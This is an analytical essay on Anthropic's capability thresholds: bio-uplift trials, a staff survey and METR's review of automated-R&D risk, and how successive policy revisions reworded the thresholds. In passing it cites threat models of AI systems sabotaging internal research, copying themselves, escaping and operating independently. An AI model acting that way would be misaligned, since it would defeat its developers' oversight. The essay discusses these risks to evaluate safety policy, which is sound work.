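Anthropic did not repeat its planning trial, the most direct of its tests, on Opus 4.6. It reserves this expensive trial for weaker models, where the result could decide between ASL-2 and ASL-3. This is a reasonable use of money, since the strongest models get ASL-3 protections anyway, but it means Anthropic collects its best evidence on the models least likely to have crossed the threshold.

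The uncertainty also undermined Anthropic's hope that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. Anthropic could adopt precautions for its own models without being sure they had crossed one, but it found that the uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

### The wet-lab trial

Anthropic wrote that it had supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people handle real cells and chemicals, and that the results were still ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but it was very likely the one described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August Risk Report cites a 1.42-times uplift from a study of 2025 models, which matches the paper's estimate.

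Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The second group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five safe tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

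Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. In a separate study, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

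Other results leaned towards AI. The AI group kept cells growing in 68.8% of cases, against 55.3% for the internet group, and did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to well over a doubling. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users' opinion of AI's help fell during the trial.

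The top of that range is below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had called acceptable in its planning trial, but the figures measure different things. Anthropic's graders marked written plans, while Hong and colleagues counted completed laboratory work. Their participants also had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours, while Anthropic's 2025 wording of the threshold allowed up to a year, or roughly 2,000 hours of full-time work. However, the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

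*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. Access to AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high. On a virology test that Anthropic also uses, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. These results are more alarming if attackers mainly lack knowledge; if they mainly lack practical skill, the laboratory trial deserves more weight. The threshold for known weapons covers the whole project, which neither study tested.

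Hong and colleagues published their paper on February 18, 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began. By then, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The company complained that laboratory studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish. Even a clear result would therefore have applied only to models that Anthropic had already surpassed.

### The staff survey on automated research

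The automated R&D threshold concerns work that Anthropic does itself, so the company can watch its researchers use the models instead of imitating a crime. Even so, its evidence on this threshold in early 2026 was no firmer than its evidence on biology.

The relevant threshold then was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that ruling this out now took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic did not rely on those assessments alone, because it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Two weeks after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic set out its evidence on the model in its first Risk Report.

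| Evidence | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Hard software problems | Solved 21.24 of 45 on average |
| Improving machine-learning code and training small models | At or near the maximum on most tasks |
| Scaled-down research projects | 0.613, above the rule-out level of 0.6 |
| Survey of 16 technical staff | None said it met the threshold |
| Pace of improvement across models | Roughly steady for about a year, with low confidence |

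Anthropic would have ruled out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher if the model had scored below a certain level on the scaled-down research projects. It scored slightly above that level, which didn't show that it was equivalent but meant that the projects couldn't rule it out. The verdict then rested mainly on the survey.

Anthropic had also surveyed staff about Opus 4.5, and its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic asked whether the model was more likely than not to be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to the software and tools around it. Staff objected that the model could not manage a vague task for a week and did not know the organisation well enough to set priorities.

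They also estimated how much more productive the model made them. The answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. That is a range from 1.3 to 8 times the work, so colleagues at one company differed about sixfold on the effect of the same model. Some of the spread must reflect their different jobs, but it makes the survey a rough measure.

### METR's review of the evidence

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, draws on unpublished material, including the survey questions, and explains how Anthropic arrived at a result of none out of 16.

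Five of the 16 at first gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering another question, and counted the missing answer as a no. METR wrote that an accurate summary would say that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. It expected Anthropic to correct the report.

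The miscounted answer matters less than the answer options, the lowest of which was a chance of less than 50%. The published result would have been the same whether all 15 people privately put the chance at 40% or at one in a thousand, and a 40% chance would hardly justify calling the risk of a catastrophe very low.

METR also thought the survey's design might have encouraged staff to give reassuring answers. The title named the safety level, and the heading of the most important table described the abilities listed as ones "we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, although METR saw only summaries of those conversations. Its own experiments on how AI affects programmers also led METR to doubt that people can judge such effects accurately.

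METR also objected to Anthropic's argument that the risk was low if Opus 4.6 could not fully replace researchers. METR replied that AI could greatly speed up progress before it replaced anyone completely, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original report. Its own tests of the model helped persuade it, as did months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a field of research. That public use is good evidence about Opus 4.6, but it came too late to inform the decision to release the model. A developer that relied on such evidence for a much more capable model would learn whether the model was dangerous only after releasing it.

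The review is also the best example so far of what outside checking can achieve. No reader of the Risk Report could have known about the missing answer. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive details.

### Replacing researchers and speeding up research

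By August 2026, Anthropic's policy set the threshold at AI that could substitute for the company's whole research staff or had doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic had a new test, CoBench, for the first condition. Mowshowitz describes it as a set of problems that the company's staff had already solved, minus those that Claude Mythos Preview could handle reliably. A model's score is the share of these problems whose root cause it can find. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%.

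Claude Mythos Preview scored 54.8% and the newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic does not plan to release according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), scored 62.8%. All three scored well below 85%. Unlike the staff survey, the test has a stated level and leaves room for higher scores. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job, and outsiders can't easily judge whether 85% is the right level.

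The size of Model 2's advance also depends on the measure. It scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on Anthropic's general capability index, a gap that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of ordinary progress. He suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 mainly for internal work, which would explain the difference. If so, a general index could miss the skill that the threshold concerns.

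Anthropic has also measured Claude's research judgment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The experiment used difficult moments in real research sessions, when someone had to choose the next step. Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a broader figure. It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, the estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the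 work was at that level or the one below, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was fully autonomous. Anthropic classified the work from internal records, including Slack messages. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that the company wants other developers to be able to reproduce the measure and third parties to validate it.

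The share of work Claude completes rose sharply, from under 1% to 26% in six months, but neither part of the threshold refers to a share of work. If Claude instantly completed 26% of the work on a 100-day project and the rest took as long as before, the project would take 74 days. That is 1.35 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. The true gain could be smaller, because people still supervise that 26%, or larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest.

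Researchers disagree just as much about how to convert faster staff into faster progress, because even fast researchers have to wait for computers to finish experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress by speeding up staff would take productivity gains about ten times larger than those it observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimates that staff would need to work about five times as fast as normal. If they really were working four times as fast, the company would be close to the threshold by Redwood's estimate but far from it by Anthropic's, which would require them to work about 40 times as fast. Redwood doubts the fourfold figure and thinks that better measurements would be hard but feasible.

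In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It rated the risk as low, but ai.rud.is noted that it was less confident in that rating because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. METR thought it plausible even then that a threshold had been crossed, and in November Anthropic announced that one had.

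The announcement reports the clearest threshold crossing by any of Anthropic's models or research programmes, yet no model had reached a pass mark. Anthropic's 85% level on CoBench concerned the replacement of researchers, and the company instead based its finding on its observed and expected pace of progress. The policy allows this, but outsiders can dispute the finding only if they know the company's normal, current and forecast rates of progress. *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had warned that public knowledge of automated research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

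### The threshold for new weapons

The novel weapons threshold is the hardest of the three to test. Researchers can give novices safe tasks that resemble producing a known virus, but nobody can safely check whether a model's design for a new, more dangerous virus would work. Anthropic relies mainly on experts who question the model and judge its ideas.

In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make new weapons. It rated the risk as low "but with substantial uncertainty". In June it reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5, but said the judgment was much less clear. The model still seemed weak at producing original ideas and at strategic judgment. Mowshowitz thought the evidence pointed to considerable uplift, and that Anthropic had played this down by stressing those weaknesses. He argues that a team of attackers might be stuck on a particular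 technical point and not need strategic advice. Despite its verdict, Anthropic took the precaution of placing strict classifiers on biological questions.

In September, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also below the threshold. Outside reviewers who worked from the published evidence agreed that the model had probably not crossed it, but they thought the evidence would be too weak for judging more powerful models. Anthropic's finding depended heavily on the opinions of perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom had assessed help with chemical weapons. In one automated test of designing genetic sequences, the reviewers estimated that the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, so a larger budget might have raised the model's score. The reviewers also found no sign that Anthropic had asked any third party to check its conclusion before release, although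 it had done so for risks from autonomous AI.

The number of experts is small partly because of the threshold itself. It concerns the skills of rare specialists, who are also the people best able to judge a model. Anthropic could consult more of them, but it could never run a trial as large as the one Hong and colleagues ran with students.

### Whether a threshold can be real but hard to measure

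Defenders of thresholds can reply that a danger can be real even if it is measured poorly. Economies enter recessions, although economists usually date the start months later and from imperfect figures. Likewise, there may be a real difference between a model that lets a determined novice make a weapon and one that doesn't, even if nobody can say which model was the first to do so. And a developer that must add protections unless it can rule out that a threshold has been crossed doesn't need to know exactly when the crossing happened.

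This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the ambiguity that no danger level exists, but a weaker one to Andreessen, who asked how people would know when they were entering a danger zone. Economists date recessions using published statistics that anyone can analyse, whereas Anthropic withholds part of its evidence.

The burden-of-proof rule also makes the timing of protections depend on how hard the tests are. A developer that adds protections as soon as its tests stop ruling a capability out will add them earlier with easy tests than with hard ones, even if the danger is the same. This does little harm while protections are cheap, but a developer facing a very expensive requirement would have a motive to look for harder tests.

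For others to be able to check the weapons threshold, it would need a pass mark that a model can reach, unlike the fivefold uplift in Anthropic's planning trial. Anthropic could give the mark and its confidential list of dangerous abilities to an outside body before testing, so that it could not secretly change either one afterwards. The trial would also have to be larger. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need a little over 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Because the model would be replaced before such a trial ended, the developer would need a rule for the meantime, such as treating every stronger model as over the threshold until the results came in.

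For automated research, Anthropic would have to publish its normal rate of progress and how it calculates its current rate, so that others could see how close the current rate was to double the normal one. METR recommended tracking early signs such as algorithmic efficiency and research spending. It also suggested larger, neutrally worded surveys in which staff could give any percentage or at least choose "less than 1%".

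Judging whether a model has crossed the threshold for new weapons will probably continue to depend on expert opinion. Outsiders could still check that opinion if independent specialists saw the unpublished results before a release and published their own assessment, as the biosecurity group SecureBio did for one of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

Anthropic has announced plans to place evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. It wants them to verify its safety practices, report incidents and monitor measurements such as Claude's share of research work. The tasks it listed do not include deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

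## Whether Anthropic's revisions moved its thresholds

Anthropic keeps the old versions of its policy online and logs the differences, so outsiders can check a rewording more easily than a test result. Six of the eight revisions up to July 2026 changed the description of at least one threshold. To check whether the thresholds move whenever Anthropic has a new model, readers can compare the old and new wording and see which models Anthropic had at the time.

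### Three questions to ask of a revision

The philosopher Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists could change a theory after a failed prediction, but he asked whether the changed theory led to anything new. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated from Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where it should be. In 1846 an observer in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that spot. Le Verrier later proposed another planet to explain Mercury's irregular orbit, but nobody ever found it. Lakatos considered a change ad hoc if all it did was rescue a theory from a failure.

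Comparing thresholds to theories can help in judging Anthropic's revisions, even though the company can reword a threshold without having made a false prediction. A good rewording leaves the company committed to act on some future model and lets outsiders tell what kind of model that would be. An ad hoc rewording does little except exempt a model the company already has.

A revision is a relocation if a model that met or neared the old threshold no longer does, though the danger is the same. It is a refinement if it describes the same danger more exactly and leaves the verdicts on existing models alone. Three questions, taken in order, help to tell which is which:

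1. Is the danger the same? A level can rise for a good reason if the danger itself shrinks. Anthropic allowed for this in 2023, when it wrote that a model might drop from ASL-3 to ASL-2 if defences against biological or cyber attacks improved.
2. Would an existing model get a different verdict? Anthropic publishes its verdicts, so this is usually easy to answer for models far from a threshold and hard for those close to it.
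3. Did Anthropic make the change with that model's results in view? A yes does not turn a refinement into a relocation, but it makes a relocation look more suspicious.

A developer might raise a capability threshold soon after a model reaches it because new evidence showed the old threshold was too low, but the public would still want to see that evidence.

Anthropic has also added thresholds for dangers it had not covered and raised a level before any model was close to reaching it, and neither change counts as a relocation or a refinement.

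### October 2024: self-copying becomes a checkpoint

In version 2.0, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as grounds for ASL-3.

| | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "Early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" | Doing "a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks" without help |
| Pass mark | Half of a set of tasks | None |
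| Result of reaching it | ASL-3 protections | More testing, and faster preparation of ASL-3 security |

Anthropic said that it had picked the 2023 level to have some threshold while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought this level called for ASL-3.

The danger was the same in both versions, and no existing model was classified differently. Anthropic had found a model similar to Claude 2 to be strictly below ASL-3. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, criticised the company for not drawing out its later models' full abilities in tests, but agreed that none had crossed the threshold. An Anthropic employee replied that the models were far enough below the threshold that better testing would have made little difference.

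Anthropic therefore raised this level before it had a model that the change would have exempted from ASL-3 protections. The change still mattered for later models, because one that passed half of the 2023 tasks would have needed those protections under the first policy but only further tests under the second. The list of thresholds in version 3.0 does not include self-copying. Anthropic's Risk Reports still cover the danger, and Mowshowitz notes that they list escape and independent operation as one of eight ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe.

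Stein-Perlman had also suspected an earlier, unannounced change, and accused Anthropic of treating the 2023 threshold as a mere warning sign when it tested Claude 3 Opus. Another commenter compared the texts and concluded that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. The commenter read the threshold as success on half of a broad range of tasks, and the five tasks Anthropic listed as only examples. Stein-Perlman withdrew the accusation, but the commenter still thought that five tasks made a poor warning sign. That concern is justified, because a model that could pass 60% of such tasks would fail at least three out of five about 32% of the time, and would then seem to be below the threshold.

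Version 2.0 also narrowed the misuse condition. The 2023 condition covered any deliberate catastrophe and included cyberattack among its examples. The 2024 threshold named only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic moved cyberattack to a list of abilities that needed more study.

Anthropic added a threshold for automated research, which in 2023 it had only guessed ASL-4 might include. A model would meet it by replacing an entry-level researcher who works remotely, or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. One commenter on Stein-Perlman's post called this threshold "much higher" than before. That is right about difficulty, since the old threshold required a model only to finish half of a set of short tasks, which is easier than doing a researcher's whole job. But the old threshold was for self-copying, which is a different danger, so Anthropic added a new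 threshold rather than raising the old one.

### March 2025: new thresholds and a dropped promise

In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic split the automated research threshold in two. AI R&D-4 covered the ability to replace an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 covered the ability to dramatically accelerate AI development. Either ability would also have met the old threshold, so the split refined it without moving it. Anthropic also added CBRN-4, a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme.

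In version 2.0, Anthropic said it would assess whether a model could replace a researcher "by performance on representative tasks". Version 2.1 dropped that phrase, and the change log does not mention the removal. The threshold stayed at the same level, but outsiders had less information about how Anthropic would measure it. Less than a year later, the company relied mainly on a staff survey to judge Claude Opus 4.6 against this threshold.

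Anthropic also dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training its first ASL-3 model, and to do the same at each later level. That promise would have always kept at least one named danger level ahead of the models. Anthropic said it made the change because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". This is a sound reason, since a model may be close to a weapons threshold but far from automating research, so there may be no single "next level" to define. Anthropic instead promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its protections. This promise is weaker because the company could reconsider the thresholds without changing them.

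The timing looks suspicious because Anthropic logged the change on March 31, 2025, less than eight weeks before it first activated ASL-3. But in October 2024, a reader of Stein-Perlman's post had asked whether the promise was already missing from version 2.0. Anthropic also kept part of the promise. By the time it released Claude Opus 4, it had described a higher danger level for both weapons and research, and had tested whether the model needed ASL-4. It had not worked out the ASL-4 protections, which it planned to describe in a later update.

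Dropping the promise did not move any threshold. But Anthropic no longer had to state the next level by any particular time, which weakened its claim to meet the first condition of the specification test, that someone states the level in advance.

### February 2026: the entry-level researcher disappears

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the AI R&D-4 threshold but warned, as it had with Claude Opus 4.5, that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect two weeks later, no longer included AI R&D-4.

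| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing staff | AI R&D-4: "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" | No threshold |
| Faster progress | AI R&D-5: two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | The same yardstick |
| Sabotage by AI | Part of the safety case due at AI R&D-4 | A threshold of its own |

The surviving threshold was high. Anthropic had estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power for the leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed a further 2.8-fold, and improvements after training another 3-fold. Together these multiply to about 35-fold growth a year, so two years' progress in one means 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Stein-Perlman pointed out that AI would have to more than double the pace of research to achieve this. If computing power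 kept growing at its usual rate, the other two factors would have to advance about 2.7 times as fast. He also warned that a developer that waited to observe such a year would by then be progressing even faster.

Anthropic had given two accounts of the danger AI R&D-4 was meant to address, so whether that danger stayed the same depends on which account is used. In October 2024, it justified the original threshold by the risk of rapid and unpredictable advances in AI. In its May 2025 change log, it wrote that the threats behind AI R&D-4 generally involved AI systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage".

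Anthropic has a good defence if the danger is sabotage. In version 3.0, it gave sabotage its own threshold, which a trusted system with wide access could meet long before it could do everything a junior researcher does. The revision therefore probably made the policy stricter about sabotage.

If the danger is runaway progress, the revision seems to have moved the threshold. The earlier rules put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so a model that was hard to rule out counted as near the threshold. By that standard, Opus 4.6 was near AI R&D-4 on February 10. On February 24, the only remaining threshold for automated research was one that the model was much further from meeting. Anthropic had just published the model's results, so it knew them when it made the revision.

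Anthropic described version 3.0 as a comprehensive rewrite and gave as its main reason that a single company cannot make AI safe if its competitors carry on without similar protections. That is a reason to change what the company promises to do at a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the ability to replace a junior researcher should no longer be a threshold. Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds, with less demanding requirements, below the one for dramatic acceleration. AI R&D-4 had been such a threshold, though it had not been easy to measure.

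A rewrite on this scale must have taken longer than two weeks, so Anthropic can't have written it just to exempt Opus 4.6 from the old threshold. But the difficulty had been visible since Opus 4.5, and later models have come closer to that threshold. Mowshowitz, describing the Risk Report of August 2026, writes that substantial numbers of Anthropic's engineers were starting to say that AI could replace junior employees within several months. If Anthropic had kept AI R&D-4, it would probably have had to treat its models as having crossed that threshold by that summer.

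### April and July 2026: "double the rate of progress"

Anthropic reworded the remaining automated R&D threshold twice in the next five months.

| Part | February (3.0) | April (3.1) | July (3.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing staff | Not a trigger | All research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Unchanged |
| Pace | Two years' progress in one | Double the baseline rate, observed or expected | Unchanged |
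| Baseline | The average for 2018–2024 | The rate expected without significant help from AI | That rate, and the fastest sustained rate seen without such help |
| If the trend continues | Not mentioned | It "could lead to even greater acceleration" | It "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

In April, Anthropic responded to readers who had pointed out that the February wording could mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. It confirmed that it meant overall progress. Anthropic wrote on its website that the update did not significantly change the substance of the policy, but acknowledged in the change log that the new definition involved "some substantive changes" to match what it had intended.

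One of those changes, the new baseline, could make the threshold either easier or harder to reach. If progress without AI's help would now be 9-fold a year, the figure Anthropic uses as an illustration, doubling that rate would give 81-fold growth, or only about 1.24 years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace. That would meet April's pace condition but not February's. If the rate without AI were 50-fold, the April wording would require 2,500-fold growth, about twice what February's did. The other new element, the replacement of the whole research staff, gave a model a second way to meet the threshold and so made the policy slightly stricter.

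The April revision probably did not change the verdict on any existing model. Anthropic's models could not replace its research staff, and the company did not think they had doubled its pace. The revision also settled a real ambiguity. It counts as a refinement, although it replaced a fixed historical baseline, which outsiders could estimate for themselves, with a rate that only Anthropic can estimate well.

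The July change is harder to defend. Anthropic decided that steady or slowing AI progress should not count as crossing the threshold, even if it was dramatically faster than it would have been without AI tools. Suppose the fastest yearly progress Anthropic achieved before AI helped much was 1 unit. Research has since become harder, so people working without AI would now manage only 0.5 units, but with AI's help the company still achieves 1 unit. That is double what it would have achieved without AI, which satisfies the April comparison, but the July wording also requires it to reach 2 units.

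Anthropic argues that the threshold exists to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI's help only makes up for research getting harder, the trend may continue as before. By Mowshowitz's account, the August Risk Report treats a doubled pace as a possible early warning and describes the danger itself as a year in which effective scale grows between a thousand-fold and ten-billion-fold. A company making steady progress would not see that much growth in a year.

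A critic can answer that the threshold should give early warning, and that the July wording would give less of it than the April wording. In the example, AI already accounts for half of all progress, and acceleration could follow quickly if research then stopped getting harder or the models improved a little more. The change from "could lead" to "seems likely to lead" also gives the company more room for judgment. Stein-Perlman judges policies like this by what he calls the LeCun test, which requires a policy to be strict enough to work even if a less worried company adopted it. He named it after the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who doubts that AI poses such risks. Under the July wording, a sceptical chief executive could always decide that further acceleration did not seem likely.

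Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and the August Risk Report covered Anthropic's models as of July 15, so the company must have been preparing its assessment while it was rewording the threshold. The case that the rewording excluded also resembled Anthropic's own situation. Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile how fast AI seemed to be advancing with a graph in the report that implied little acceleration, and guessed that progress was getting harder in some ways.

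Even so, the July wording probably did not change whether Anthropic's models met the threshold. Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled its rate of research progress, so by that estimate the models would have fallen short under the April wording too. In November, with the July wording still in force, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Since the threshold could still be met, the July wording was not merely a rescue in Lakatos's terms. It may have delayed the announcement, but nobody can tell by how much without the rates of progress, which Anthropic has not published.

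### Claude Opus 4.6 under three wordings

Claude Opus 4.6 is the best model for comparing the wordings, because Anthropic judged it in the same month as the rewrite and published much of its evidence. That evidence included a staff survey, a roughly steady pace of improvement, and a research test that did not rule out AI R&D-4.

| Version | What the model would have to do | Verdict on Opus 4.6 | Could a reasonable judge disagree? |
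|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Replace an entry-level researcher (AI R&D-4) | Not crossed, according to Anthropic | Yes, if the evidence was too weak for a rule-out |
| 2.2 | Bring about roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year (AI R&D-5) | Not crossed | Unlikely |
| 3.0 | Fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Not crossed | Unlikely |
| 3.4 | Replace the whole research staff | Not crossed | No |
| 3.4 | Double the pace compared with both baselines | Not crossed | Unlikely |

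The verdict could change only in the first row. Staff said that Opus 4.6 could not manage a vague task for a week, which is good evidence that it could not fully do a junior researcher's job. But under version 2.2, Anthropic had the burden of proof and had to allow for widely available improvements, such as better prompting and software tools. A strict judge could have believed the staff and still applied the rule for a crossed threshold, because one test had failed to rule the ability out and the survey was imprecise.

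Under version 3.0, the same judge would have had an easy decision, because nobody has published evidence that progress was anywhere near 1,000-fold a year. A steady pace alone doesn't prove that progress was slower than double the 2018–2024 average, since it could have been steady and already very fast. Under version 3.4, the question about staff is even easier, because a model that can't be trusted with a vague task for a week can't replace every research scientist and engineer in the company.

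The practical stakes for this model were small because Anthropic already kept its best models under ASL-3 and had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Those measures were close to what crossing AI R&D-4 would have required. The example is better evidence that the threshold moved than that protections lapsed. A slightly better model that could do all of a junior researcher's work but had not doubled the pace of progress would clearly have crossed a threshold in early February 2026, but not in March.

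### May 2026: what counts as help with a new weapon

Anthropic has described the novel weapons threshold in three ways since March 2025.

| Part | March 2025 (CBRN-4) | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | Moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
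| What the model does | "Substantially uplift" their development of weapons | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts, from design to release |
| Scale of harm | Not stated | "Far beyond" COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

In February, Anthropic broadened the first part to cover terrorist groups as well as states, but it also raised the level of harm required. For the next three months, a model that helped a team create a disease as deadly as COVID-19 would not have met the threshold. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview during that period. The February wording also left nuclear and radiological weapons out of both this threshold and the one for known weapons.

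In version 3.3, of May 26, Anthropic again lowered the level of harm required but narrowed the kind of help that counts. The model must now stand in for a world-leading specialist and take the team through the whole project. Anthropic said the change was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". The older text gives this some support. In 2025 Anthropic had explained CBRN-4 as lifting a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to nearly the level of a world-class state programme, and the May wording is closer to that idea than the February wording was.

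The May revision made the threshold easier to meet in some cases and harder in others, as two hypothetical models show. The first can replace a leading virologist on a project to make a pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19. It meets the May threshold but not February's. The second can't replace anyone, but it solves one difficult technical problem for an expert team working on something far more harmful. That help is significant, so the model arguably meets the February threshold, but it does not meet May's.

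Mowshowitz's objection concerns cases like the second. He thinks it is reasonable to put the replacement of scarce experts first, but worries about looking only at that path. When Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below the threshold in June, it stressed the model's weakness at original ideas and strategic judgment. Those weaknesses matter a great deal if a model has to stand in for a leading scientist, but less if it only has to help significantly.

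Mythos 5 might therefore have received a different verdict under the February wording. This is far from certain, because Anthropic could still have argued that the model's help did not extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19. The company has not said which results it had when it changed the wording, but it probably had some, since the launch was only weeks away. The revision may have moved the threshold, or it may have honestly corrected a badly drafted sentence. The published evidence does not strongly favour either reading.

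### Whether thresholds move when models reach them

Mowshowitz expects developers to change or sidestep a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, but he does not think thresholds should be permanent. He argues that if developers could never relax a rule, they would never dare to write a strict one. He objects that they relax rules too easily, especially when a release is pending. He wants a much higher bar for such changes, and he wants companies to keep a commitment even when doing so hurts them and they have come to think it was a mistake. He concludes that "our civilization seems to lack this technology", referring to the original if-then commitments.

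The removal of AI R&D-4 fits his description well. Opus 4.6 came close to the threshold, nobody at Anthropic seems to have thought this made the model dangerous, and Anthropic removed the threshold. But he was writing six months later, so he did not predict the removal. The November finding on automated research is a better test because it came after he had stated his view. Anthropic announced that crossing under the threshold's existing wording, rather than changing the definition first to avoid the finding. It might still reword the threshold, and people disagree about whether this crossing is harmless.

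The threshold for known weapons is stronger evidence against him. Its description of who gets help, and with what, has hardly changed since October 2024. In that time, Anthropic's models have gone from well below the threshold to a level the company treats as over it. In February 2026, Anthropic limited the threshold to chemical and biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage, but it still treated its best models as over the threshold. Protections against misuse in biology were ready and fairly cheap by then, which may be why the company felt little pressure to move the threshold.

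A count of the changes gives critics only modest support. Seven made a threshold harder to meet or took one away:

- the downgrading of self-copying (October 2024)
- the narrowing of misuse to four kinds of weapon (October 2024)
- the removal of AI R&D-4 (February 2026)
- the narrower scope of the weapons thresholds (February 2026)
- the higher bar on harm from new weapons (February 2026)
- the narrower definition of help with new weapons (May 2026)
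- the second baseline for automated research (July 2026)

Six made the policy stricter:

- the first threshold for automated research (October 2024)
- CBRN-4 (March 2025)
- the sabotage threshold (February 2026)
- the inclusion of groups other than states in the novel weapons threshold (February 2026)
- the replacement of the whole research staff as a second trigger (April 2026)
- the lower bar on harm from new weapons (May 2026)

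The split of the automated research threshold and its new baseline of April 2026 had no clear direction.

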